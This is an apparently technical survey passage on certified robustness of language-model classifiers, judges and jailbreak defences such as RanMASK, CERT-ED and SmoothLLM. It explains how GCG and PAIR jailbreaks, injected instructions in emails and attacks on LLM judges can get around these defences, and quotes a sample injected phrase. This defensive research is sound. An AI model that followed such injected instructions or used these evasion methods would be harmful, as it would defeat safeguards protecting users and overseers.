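| 1 | 0.050 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 0.144 | 64.4% |
| 5 | 0.230 | 73.0% |
| 9 | 0.382 | 88.2% |
| 12 | 0.480 | 98.0% |
| 13 | 0.509 | impossible |

Even a perfect vote certifies at most 12 replaced words. Small samples can still certify several words, which helps when each run calls a large language model. At a failure rate of 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies ten words with 100 copies and four with 20.

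A longer text barely raises the limit if the visible share stays the same. With 50 of 1,000 words visible, a perfect vote certifies 13 replacements. To certify 100 replacements, the defender could leave only six words visible, and few decisions can be made from six random words.

Hiding values works better than replacing them at random because the base model can tell which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods on ImageNet-sized inputs, with both set to certify one change at the same vote share. Hiding left slightly fewer genuine values in each copy but conveyed more than twice as much information about the original. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the median certificate rose from four pixels with random replacement to eight with hiding. On ImageNet it rose from one to 16, and the classifier that used hiding was 61% accurate, compared with 76% for an ordinary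 network.

The argument works for any input made of separate parts, and later researchers hide whole documents or memory entries in the same way.

### RanMASK and its extra factor

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied ablation to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, calling their method RanMASK. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa suit the method because they learn by predicting masked words. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same masking to protect systems that rank documents.

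On AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, RanMASK certified predictions against a median of five replaced words when it hid 90% of the words. Accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when it hid only 40%. On SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the best median was two words. With 90% of the words hidden, training failed and accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. A single word such as "love" often determines whether a review is positive, and most of the masked copies no longer contained it.

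These figures depend on an approximation that weakens the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the share of votes for A among copies that show at least one replaced word. This is sound in principle, because an attacker cannot take votes from A on copies where A had none, but β depends on which words the attacker replaces. They estimated β for randomly chosen words, whereas a real attacker would choose the words that matter most. They found the estimate close to the overall vote share p_A and used p_A instead.

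Setting β = p_A can certify too large a radius, as the 100-word email with five visible words shows. If A has 70% of the vote, the original formula certifies four replacements, while setting β = p_A certifies six. A base model could produce that 70% by returning A on every copy that shows at least one of five particular words, which is 23% of copies, and on 61% of the rest. If an attacker replaces those five words with ones that make the model return another class, A's share falls to 47% and A loses, even though five replacements is within the certified six.

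The practical difference is often smaller. For a 38-word news item with four words visible, certifying five replacements requires 95% of the vote under the original formula and 90% under the approximation. But the published medians are estimates for typical replacements, and a defender who wants a proof should set β to 1.

RanMASK also helps against attacks that aren't restricted to the certified limit. TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, reduced accuracy on AG News to 15.8% for an undefended model and 55.1% for RanMASK. But the protection varies greatly between attacks. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), an attack called MAYA reduced RanMASK's accuracy on the same dataset to 19.8%.

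The certificate also depends on what counts as a word. If the system splits text at spaces, a fraudster can replace one word with "ignore-the-purchase-order-and-approve", and a one-word certificate covers that change. If the system hides the model's own tokens instead, the same string counts as many changes.

### Restricting the attacker to synonyms

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words in the input with synonyms from a table and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the resulting texts. The perturbation set contains every text an attacker can make by swapping words for their listed synonyms.

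The size of the guarantee depends on how much the lists overlap. Suppose the system replaces each word with a random entry from a list of ten, and the attacker's substitute has a list that shares nine of those entries. After r substitutions, the original and attacked texts share 0.9^r of their copies, so the vote can move by up to 1 − 0.9^r, and a unanimous vote certifies six substitutions. If each substitute has the same list as the word it replaces, the attacker can replace every word in the email without changing the distribution of copies.

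This can protect far more words than ablation does, but only against substitutes in the defender's table. Zeng and colleagues object that the defender can't force an attacker to use that table. Published attacks use up to 50 synonyms per word, generate substitutes with a language model, or misspell words. In the invoice email, the certificate might cover replacing "pay" with "settle" but not changing the account number. Excluding the account number can be an advantage, since a new one ought to change the decision.

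### Inserted words

None of these certificates extends to inserted text. A base model could return "hold" for every text with 100 positions and "approve" for every text with 101. Masking hides words but leaves the number of positions unchanged, so every masked copy of a 100-word email produces "hold", and the system certifies that answer against 12 replaced words. If a fraudster inserts one word, every copy produces "approve". The votes on the original email cannot rule out such a model, so a certificate for replacements gives no guarantee against even one insertion. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about every certificate that covers only substitutions.

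Text-CRS, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt to certify robustness to four word operations (synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion). It treats them as combinations of changes to word order and changes to embeddings, and adds random noise to both. But its guarantee holds only for embedding changes within a limit, and an inserted word can have an embedding far outside that limit. Huang and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS certifies a radius of zero for every text longer than two words when the radius is measured in edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Its certificates are still somewhat useful if the attacker can use only words with similar embeddings.

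### Deleting words at random

Deletion solves the problem because it varies the length of the copies. Huang and colleagues introduced RS-Del in 2023 for detecting malicious software. It deletes each token independently with probability q and joins the remaining tokens. *CERT-ED* extends the method to text and to more than two classes.

If a fraudster inserts r words, the system deletes all of them in a share q^r of the copies, and what remains has the same distribution as copies of the honest email. Class A therefore keeps at least q^r · p_A of the vote. If the fraudster instead replaces r words, the system deletes all the replaced words in a share q^r of the copies, so the vote moves by at most 1 − q^r. Deletion alone can thus protect against all three kinds of edit, because it reduces different texts to the same shorter one.

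For any mixture of edits, the certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies

q^r ≥ 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2

where p_B is the runner-up's share. With a perfect vote the right-hand side is one half. The largest possible radius is therefore three edits if the system deletes 80% of the words, six at 90% and 13 at 95%.

Huang and colleagues certified each text using 4,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.05. On a collection of emails averaging 228 words, their spam filter deleted 90% of the words. At least half of the emails had a certified radius of six edits, the largest possible at that deletion rate. Accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% without smoothing. In one example, an attacker had got a spam message past an undefended filter by inserting two words, and the certified radius was three. The median radius was eight edits on longer news articles but only two on film reviews, where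 accuracy also fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Deletion therefore has little effect on accuracy when evidence for the answer is spread through the text, as it often is in spam, but a large effect when the answer depends on one word.

Methods with larger certificates sometimes resisted attacks less well in practice. Against Clare, an attack that also inserts words, CERT-ED kept 67.9% accuracy on AG News and RanMASK kept 77.3%, although only CERT-ED's proof covers insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to speed. CERT-ED runs about three times faster than RanMASK, so Clare could query it about 8,900 times on average within the ten-minute limit, compared with about 4,300 times for RanMASK.

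Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on length. The simple argument above no longer applies, because it assumes the same rate for the original and altered texts, and an attacker who inserts words changes the rate. The new proof starts from the longest sequence of words that the two texts share and works out the worst possible base model when the rates differ. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius.

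AdaptDel's median certificate covers up to 10^30 times as many texts as those of earlier methods. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by the vocabulary size and by the number of places to make the edit. In the *CERT-ED* results, one edit corresponds to a factor of between about two million and 18 million for texts of a few hundred words, so a factor of 10^30 amounts to four or five more edits.

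*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the noise to the content of the text. It defends against backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker builds into a model during training. The system searches the text for segments that strongly affect the output and randomises them more heavily. Since the attacker writes part of the text, they can influence where the noise goes. A proof for such a system has to allow for this, as AdaptDel's proof does for length.

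### Large models that fill the gaps

RanMASK and CERT-ED train the base model on damaged text, which is impractical for a large model that the defender can only access through an online service. In self-denoised smoothing, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model first fills in the hidden words and then classifies the completed text. *MaskPure* (2024) fills in hidden words in a similar way but uses a standard BERT classifier.

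The ablation proof still holds if the model fills the gaps using only the visible words. When the mask hides every word the attacker replaced, the original and attacked emails give the same masked copy, so the completed texts have the same distribution. The filling step then counts as part of the base model, as denoisers do for images.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds two filters to this approach. Before certification, a language model ranks the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The second filter discards randomly altered copies whose meaning differs too much from the rest. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 copies per text, the average certified radius was 3.5 words on AG News and 1.6 on SST2. Self-denoised smoothing with the same first filter reached 3.1 and 1.4.

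Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the text that the first filter keeps, but an attacker edits the original. Suppose the filter keeps 20 words of a 100-word email. Adding one word to the email might change the ranking enough to replace eight of those 20 words. The filtered versions would then differ in at least eight places, so a radius of three words would not cover the attack. The radius therefore applies to the 20-word extract, and it gives no guarantee for the email unless someone also proves that small edits cannot change the selection much. Hiding words first and filtering each copy afterwards would avoid the problem, because the filter would then be part of the base model.

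The other steps weaken the proof too. The proof requires the original and attacked texts to produce identical copies whenever the attacker's replacements are hidden. The formal definition ensures this by filling the gaps from the masked text, but the implementation fills them with synonyms of the hidden words, which depend on what the attacker wrote. Discarding copies adds another error: if the second filter keeps half of the copies, a change that affects 14.4% of all copies could affect 28.8% of those that remain, but the formula still uses 14.4%. Wang and colleagues also replace a worst-case factor with p_A, much as RanMASK does.

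The average radius reported on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, is 1.2 words. A valid one-word certificate would guarantee the same answer when "three apples" becomes "five apples", so the system would get at least one of the two problems wrong.

As a practical defence, CluCERT reduced the success rate of TextBugger, an attack that misspells and replaces words, to 29.8% on AG News, compared with 47.1% for RanMASK and 34.4% for self-denoised smoothing. But the reported radii do not certify the text that a user submits.

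### Text combined with images

Many inputs have both discrete and continuous parts, such as an email with a scanned invoice. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness to an attack that changes both, because each assumes that the other part is unchanged. Such an attack might reduce a 90% majority by 30 percentage points through the text and another 30 through the image. Neither change alone would overturn the majority, but together they could.

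A cautious defender can apply the two bounds in turn. With p_A = 0.9, replacing three words in the earlier email can lower the vote to 0.756 at worst. With a vote of 0.756, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 gives an image radius of 0.35, compared with 0.64 if the text stays the same.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact joint limit for text and images. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the probability ratio for a copy is the text ratio times the image ratio. The worst base model ranks copies by this product, so a copy with weak text evidence can still count if its image evidence is strong. The Gaussian noise also breaks the ties that discrete noise creates, which reduces the calculation to finding one threshold. The resulting guarantee is the best possible from the vote share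 alone.

They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks text and images against a safety policy, using 400 memes in which the text and image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The attacker may add tokens at the end of the text and make small changes to the image. On the 100 examples where the methods could certify anything, the average certified image radius was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for image smoothing alone. The certificates covered an average of 3.1 added tokens. If the attacker could instead replace any token, the average fell to 0.33 tokens.

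These figures are not comparable with those for majority votes, because the filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) look unsafe. At this threshold, an image that looks unsafe in only half of its copies has a certified radius of 3.91σ, while a majority vote would certify nothing. But harmless inputs can easily trigger the filter, and the certificate covers only "unsafe" verdicts.

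The low threshold also explains why Delattre and colleagues replace added tokens at random instead of hiding them. Hiding tokens makes some copies of the original impossible to produce after the attack, so the worst-case share of "unsafe" votes can fall to zero. Every copy remains possible with random replacement, and even a tiny remaining share is enough to flag the input.

### How much text the certificates cover

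The table lists the methods with the sizes their developers or later researchers report.

| Method | Changes covered | Typical certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of values | Any new values at a limited number of positions | Median of 4 pixels on MNIST, 1 on ImageNet |
| Randomised ablation | Same | Median of 8 pixels on MNIST, 16 on ImageNet |
| RanMASK | Replaced words | Median of 5 words on AG News, 2 on SST2, using an approximation |
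| SAFER | Synonyms from the defender's table | Up to every word, if the lists overlap enough |
| Text-CRS | One type of word operation, within limits on embeddings | Zero in edit distance for texts over two words |
| CERT-ED | Any insertions, deletions and replacements | Median of 2 to 8 words |
| AdaptDel | Same | Up to four or five edits more than earlier methods |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Replaced words | Average of 3.1 words on AG News, 1.4 on SST2, measured on filtered text |
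| CluCERT | Replaced words in the filtered text | Average of 3.5 words on AG News, 1.6 on SST2, without a valid proof for the original text |
| Hybrid smoothing | Tokens added at the end, plus a small change to an image | Average of 3.1 tokens, or one token and an image radius of 3.76, at a very low threshold |

For the payment agent, the deletion methods fit the real threat best, because a fraudster is more likely to add instructions than to replace existing words one for one. But their guarantees cover far too few inserted words to protect against an ordinary injected paragraph. To cover 60 inserted words, the system would have to delete nearly 99% of the text, even if every copy voted the same way. Each copy of an honest 100-word email would then have about one word left to judge it by.

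## What can be certified when the output is free text?

Randomised smoothing counts how often the same answer comes up, but a language model rarely writes the same reply twice. One copy of the invoice email may produce "I've put this payment on hold" and the next "Payment held until we have a purchase order". Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that smoothing is useless if every wording counts as a separate class. A vote on exact wording would also favour whichever decision the model words most uniformly. Each workaround replaces the reply with something that can repeat, such as a label, an action or a single token, and the certificate then covers only the replacement.

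### Judging the replies

Seferis and colleagues study vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and return text. Their system adds Gaussian noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged and collects a reply for each noisy copy. A second model, which they call an oracle, labels each reply harmful or harmless. Together the two models form a classifier with two classes, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly. If the model refuses a harmful request on most noisy copies, no sufficiently small change to the image can turn that majority into compliance. However, the smoothed system returns only a label instead of a reply.

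For open questions, the judge compares replies by meaning. The first reply starts a group. Each later reply joins an existing group if the judge rates it as equivalent, and otherwise starts a new one. The system returns the reply that represents the largest group.

These groups can depend on the order of the replies, because reply A may seem equivalent to B, and B to C, even when A and C clearly differ. The standard proof needs labels fixed before counting starts. A defender could meet this condition by choosing a reference reply from a first batch and then checking only whether each fresh reply means the same as the reference.

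### A judge with a 5% error rate

The theorem treats the model and the judge as a single classifier, so a certificate for the majority label holds even if the judge makes mistakes. To conclude that most replies are actually harmless, the defender must also know how often the judge is wrong.

Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels a share ε of the replies, and that ε is the same for harmful and harmless ones. If a share p of the replies is harmless, the judge labels as harmless a share

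q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Solving for p gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose 90% of the replies are harmless (p = 0.9) and the judge mislabels 5% of harmless replies and 5% of harmful ones. The judge then labels q = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the replies harmless. The margin above one half falls from 40 percentage points to 36, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.54, ignoring sampling error. A defender who knows that the error rate ε is exactly 5% can recover the full radius with the formula for p. Seferis and colleagues also prove that a defender who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use q, because equal error rates move the vote towards a tie.

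An upper limit on the judge's error rate ε is not enough for the correction, because the calculated harmless share p rises with ε. If the judge errs on 1% of replies and labels 86% harmless, the true share is 86.7%, but entering an upper limit of 5% in the formula gives 90%.

Judges may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) therefore use two separate error rates, estimated from replies that people have also labelled. The table shows what can be certified from a judged share of 86% under different assumptions, with σ = 0.5.

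| Judge's errors | Share of replies that are harmless | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 5% of harmless and 5% of harmful replies | 90.0% | 0.64 |
| Makes no errors | 86.0% | 0.54 |
| Passes 10% of harmful replies, never flags harmless ones | 84.4% | 0.51 |
| Passes 34% of harmful replies, never flags harmless ones | 78.8% | 0.40 |

The judges in the first and third rows have the same average error rate on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. A defender who uses the third judge without correcting q certifies too large a radius. The last row adds 24 percentage points to the third judge's miss rate. This is the largest increase that Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* when they made small changes such as altering the style of the replies.

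In the extreme case, a judge labels every reply harmless. If 45% of the replies are harmful, its error rate is 45%, still below one half. With 10,000 copies, its unanimous labels would give a radius of 1.60, although the true majority of 55% supports only 0.06.

### Attacks on the judge

The theorem treats the model and judge as one function of the image. Its guarantee therefore also covers altered images inside the certified ball that make the model write a reply designed to confuse the judge.

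Certification is dangerous when the input is already an attack, because the system then certifies the judge's verdict on the attacker's own material. In the tests by Seferis and colleagues, a language model judges whether each reply is harmful. The reply is part of the judge's prompt, so it could contain instructions to the judge. Eiras and colleagues report that attacks on the text of a reply made some judges classify every harmful reply as harmless. On such an input, the judge would vote "harmless" every time, and smoothing would certify that verdict.

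*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on models' replies to harmful requests, most of which were disguised by an attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. One was right only 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which violates even the assumption that ε is below one half. Adding more judges may not help, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

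These results probably overstate everyday error rates, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. But an attacker would look for the kind of replies that are difficult for judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that judges' error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, so a company would have to measure them on its own model's replies to noisy inputs, and again whenever it changes the model.

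### How many replies the vote needs

To find out how few replies would suffice, Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for how the average certified radius depends on the number of copies, n:

radius with n copies / radius with unlimited copies ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n

Here z depends on the failure rate and is 3.29 for a rate of 0.001. The rule comes from approximating the Clopper–Pearson bound and converting it into a radius. It assumes that the winning label has at least 70% of the vote on nearly all inputs. It predicts that 100 copies give 46% of the full radius, 1,000 give 83% and 10,000 give 95%.

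They conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice with minimal loss. By their own rule, reducing 100,000 samples to 1,000 keeps 84% of the radius, which supports the claim, but reducing them to 100 keeps only 47%.

The tests gave LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank, together with an image, and used Gemma 2 as the judge. With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about half as large as with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, on four A100 graphics processors. One request could not be certified because the model complied with it on most noisy copies.

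The tests used requests and an image from an earlier study of image-based jailbreaks, but they measured certified radii and did not run the attacks against the smoothed system. The certificates also hold only for the exact prompt tested, so they don't cover a reworded request.

### A guarantee about a distribution of replies

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues still applies when the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Each run draws new noise and new tokens, so p is a probability over both.

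The guarantee then concerns the majority of possible replies, but a user normally receives only one. Suppose 95% of the replies are harmless and σ = 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.82. A change of length 0.4 could lower the harmless share to 80%, so that one reply in five would be harmful while the certificate remained valid.

A defender can require that a share τ of the replies, larger than a majority, stay harmless after an attack. The radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). Delattre and colleagues use the same formula with a very low threshold in their safety filter. If 99.9% of the replies are harmless without an attack and σ = 0.5, requiring 99% after an attack instead of a majority reduces the radius from 1.55 to 0.38. Showing that the share is at least 99.9% takes about 6,900 replies, all of them harmless, at a failure rate of 0.001.

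### Actions from a fixed list

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, its output needs hardly any judging. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a service robot with commands such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open". Each command is a class, so the judge only has to correct typing errors. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed system issues the same command.

"Approve" and "hold" fit this scheme, but a certificate for "approve" does not cover the details that often come with the action, such as the amount to be paid or the message to the supplier.

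### Numbers and vectors

Suppose the payment agent reads the total from a scanned invoice. Noise may produce many slightly different readings, none with a majority. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median reading instead. For any threshold t, whether a reading is below t is a yes-or-no question, so the half-space argument limits how much an attack can change the share of readings below t. An attack of length r can therefore move the median only as far as the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original readings.

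With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If these are €4,780 and €4,815, the median stays between those amounts, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

A plain average has no comparable guarantee if readings can be arbitrarily large. One reading of €1 trillion in a million copies would add €1 million to the average, and a sample of 10,000 copies would probably miss it. An attack could also make such readings more frequent. Fixed limits on the output allow a certificate, but it is weak if the range is wide. If readings are limited to between zero and €1 million and their average is €4,800, the same attack could raise that average to about €18,300.

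*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends the approach to any output with a suitable measure of distance. The system returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any permitted attack. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs after the attack then has a radius of at most R. These two balls must share an output, because one holds more than half of them and the other holds at least half, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

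Finding the exact centre can take too much computation. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the boxes drawn before and after an attack.

The method could also work with hidden words. In the 100-word email with five visible words, replacing three words affects at most 14.4% of the copies. R must therefore be large enough for the ball to contain more than 64.4% of the replies.

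Distances between texts are harder to interpret. Cosine distance, a common measure for documents, compares the directions of their embeddings. It satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, which raises the limit to 10R. With R = 0.1, the certified distance is 1.0, which allows two embeddings to be at right angles, with zero cosine similarity. Even texts a small distance apart may give different instructions, since "approve the payment" and "do not approve the payment" differ by only two words.

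Averaging works for vectors of fixed length because they are bounded. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average the vectors that an image encoder produces and certify a minimum similarity between the result and the original vector. With σ = 0.5, adding a denoiser and a module that refines the vectors raised the average certified radius for the CLIP encoder from 0.10 to 0.46. The guarantee extends to tasks that compare vectors directly, such as matching captions to pictures, but not to text that a language model writes from the vectors.

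### One token at a time

A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so generating each token is a classification. *CertMoE* (2026) suggests that existing certificates could in principle apply to each step, although its experiments cover only text classification.

A certificate for one token assumes that the preceding text stays the same. As Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, an attack that changes an early token invalidates the certificates for all later ones. A certificate for the whole sequence covers only attacks too small to change any of its tokens, so its radius is the smallest of the tokens' radii. A near tie between "Please" and "Kindly" at one token can therefore reduce the radius for a whole paragraph to almost zero. The failure probabilities also add up, so if each token's certificate has a 0.001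 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong can be as high as 10%.

Ghitu and Wicker measured how far into a reply such guarantees extend when an attacker alters training data instead of the input. They trained 20 versions of a small language model on separate parts of a dataset and let them vote on each token. For the model OLMo-1B, the certified opening of a reply averaged 6.1 tokens against one altered training example and 0.5 against nine. An improved voting rule raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8. Voting on whole phrases avoids the dependence on earlier tokens, but longer phrases spread the votes over more wordings.

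They also certify a weaker property, that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. Harmless changes of wording no longer matter. Against one altered example, the guarantee covered an average of 20 to 25 tokens, depending on the model. But the defender has to specify the harmful text in advance, and a paraphrase of it may be enough for an attacker.

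## What do the certificates for jailbreak defences assume?

Published jailbreak certificates cover only a few of the ways an attacker could disguise a harmful request. SmoothLLM's certificate applies only to attacks that stop working after a known number of character changes. Erase-and-check covers every short addition to a harmful request, but only if a filter recognises the request without the addition. Certificates of the kind used for text classifiers need neither assumption, but they cover changes to only a few words.

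### A vote among altered copies

GCG, an automated attack from 2023, appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request so that the model complies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the string's characters at random could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of the whole prompt and replaces a small share of the characters in each copy with random ones. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the judge's majority verdict.

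Let α be the probability that the alterations to one copy defuse the attack, so that the model's answer is safe. The alterations are independent, so the number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution. The vote goes the defender's way with probability

P(defended) = Σ C(N,t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

A tied vote counts as safe. With ten altered copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4% chance of a safe result, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%. At an α of 0.3, a single copy would give a 30% chance, and 20 copies would give 5%. Voting makes the more likely outcome for one copy even more likely, so it helps the defender only if α is above one half.

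In tests on models of the time, GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target complies. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. Altering the characters also made ordinary questions harder for the model to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters replaced, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%.

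The formula assumes that the judge's labels are correct. In the GCG tests, the judge looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a jailbreak. When SmoothLLM replaced 20% of the characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the text made no sense, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak. SmoothLLM also needs its judge in deployment, because the judge's labels determine which answer the user receives. A defender with an accurate judge could use it to block harmful answers directly, without copies or votes.

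Robey and colleagues also tried a stricter rule under which one safe answer out of ten wins the vote. At α = 0.3, this raises the chance of a correct vote from 15% to 97%. But as they describe the rule, the system then answers the original prompt, which for a working jailbreak produces the harmful answer. The low attack success rates they report for this version, at most 2% for GCG, don't fit that description. Either way, the binomial formula gives no guarantee about the answer to the original prompt, because that prompt wasn't part of the vote.

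### From k-instability to a probability

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an adversarial suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters are changed and works if fewer are.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which the last m_S form the suffix, and SmoothLLM selects M positions at random. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

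P(i) = C(m_S,i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m,M)

SmoothLLM fills each selected position with a random character from an alphabet of v characters. The new character happens to equal the old one with probability 1/v, so slightly fewer than i characters change on average. Let h(i) be the probability that at least k of the i replacements differ from the originals. Then

α = Σ P(i) · h(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

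The published formula has C(M,i) instead of C(m_S,i). This must be a mistake, because with C(M,i), α could never exceed 0.3% in the example below.

The table applies the corrected formula to a prompt of 168 characters with a 95-character suffix, the average lengths in the Llama 2 tests. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt and replaces 5% of the characters in each, or eight, with characters drawn from an alphabet of 100.

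| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy defuses it (α) | Chance that the vote defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 92.5% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% |
| 6 | 23.2% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

If an attack can tolerate two more changed characters, raising k from 4 to 6, the defence goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. The defender can respond by replacing 16 characters instead of eight, which raises α at k = 8 from 0.8% to 78%, and the vote then succeeds 99% of the time. But this makes the prompt harder for the model to read, and an attack that tolerates 16 changes would still succeed every time.

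The calculation also ignores replacements that fall in the harmful request itself. These could help the defender by making the request unintelligible, or help the attacker if the model no longer recognises the misspelt request as harmful.

### One attack or every attack in a set

Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but its logical form differs from that of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Cohen's theorem uses the votes on an input x to establish a result for every altered input within a radius, and it assumes nothing about the base model. The SmoothLLM result applies to one attacked prompt, with no perturbation set or radius. It assumes how the model responds to every altered version of that prompt and gives the probability that the vote defeats the attack. Robey and colleagues say in an appendix that SmoothLLM and randomised smoothing are "not directly comparable".

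The probabilities also mean different things. Cohen's failure rate covers only the chance that unlucky sampling produced an invalid certificate. If the certificate is valid, repeating an attack within the radius doesn't help the attacker. In SmoothLLM, a 99.4% defence probability means that the same attack gets through about six times in a thousand, so an attacker who submits it 110 times has about an even chance of at least one success.

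The defender also can't look up k for an incoming prompt, because they don't know whether it contains an attack suffix, where the suffix begins, or how many of its characters matter. A defender who already had the attack string could estimate α without any assumption about k by running altered copies and counting the safe answers, but they could also just block the string. The certificate matters for unfamiliar attacks, and the theorem sets no upper limit on the k that an attacker might achieve.

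SmoothLLM alters far too few characters for the same votes to support a certificate of Cohen's type. To build one, a defender could start from the plain harmful request, count how often the model refuses altered copies, and apply the worst-case argument for random replacement by Lee and colleagues. When SmoothLLM replaces eight of 168 characters, any given character survives in about 95% of copies. A worst-case model could refuse only when the original character is present at one position, so a single change there could lower the share of refusals by about 95 percentage points. Even a unanimous vote keeps its majority only if it drops by less than 50 points. To certify a single changed character, the defender would have to replace about half of the text, and few models could still interpret the request.

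### Fitting the breaking point to data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really have a sharp breaking point. Using 500 harmful requests, they generated GCG and PAIR attacks on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then measured the success rate as they changed more and more characters. The rate declined gradually and levelled off above zero. A curve of the form

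success rate after i changes = a · e^(−bi) + c

fitted the results closely. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. PAIR's success declined more slowly and levelled off higher, because its effect lies in the meaning of the prompt and survives typing errors.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among altered copies with at least k changed characters in the suffix, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The original definition required this probability to be zero. Even if every copy with fewer than k changes lets the attack through, α is then at least

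(1 − ε) · Σ P(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

where P(i) is the probability from the SmoothLLM calculation.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to defeat GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time, so it sets ε at 0.05. The fitted curve for attack success falls below 5% at 5.5 character changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 replacements, at least six replacements fall in the suffix with probability 97.8%. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives α, the probability that a single copy defeats the attack, a value of at least 92.9%. They recommend ten copies. By their formula, two copies would defeat the attack 99.5% of the time, and ten would fail about twice in 100,000 attempts.

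Such a low failure rate should arouse suspicion because of how ε is estimated. The binomial formula needs the α of a single attack, but the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose that 95% of attack strings always fail after six changes and the other 5% never do. The average success rate is then 5%, which matches ε = 0.05. But the vote always fails against the resilient 5%, so the defence stops at most about 95% of strings, no matter how many copies it uses. The measured curves level off, as they would if some attacks were much more resilient than others, although this doesn't prove that they are.

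Kumarappan and Mehrotra also offer a tighter version that uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than k changes, instead of assuming the attack always succeeds on them. If the curve is too optimistic for a particular attack, the calculated α can exceed the true one. The tighter version is therefore an estimate, though they call it a lower bound.

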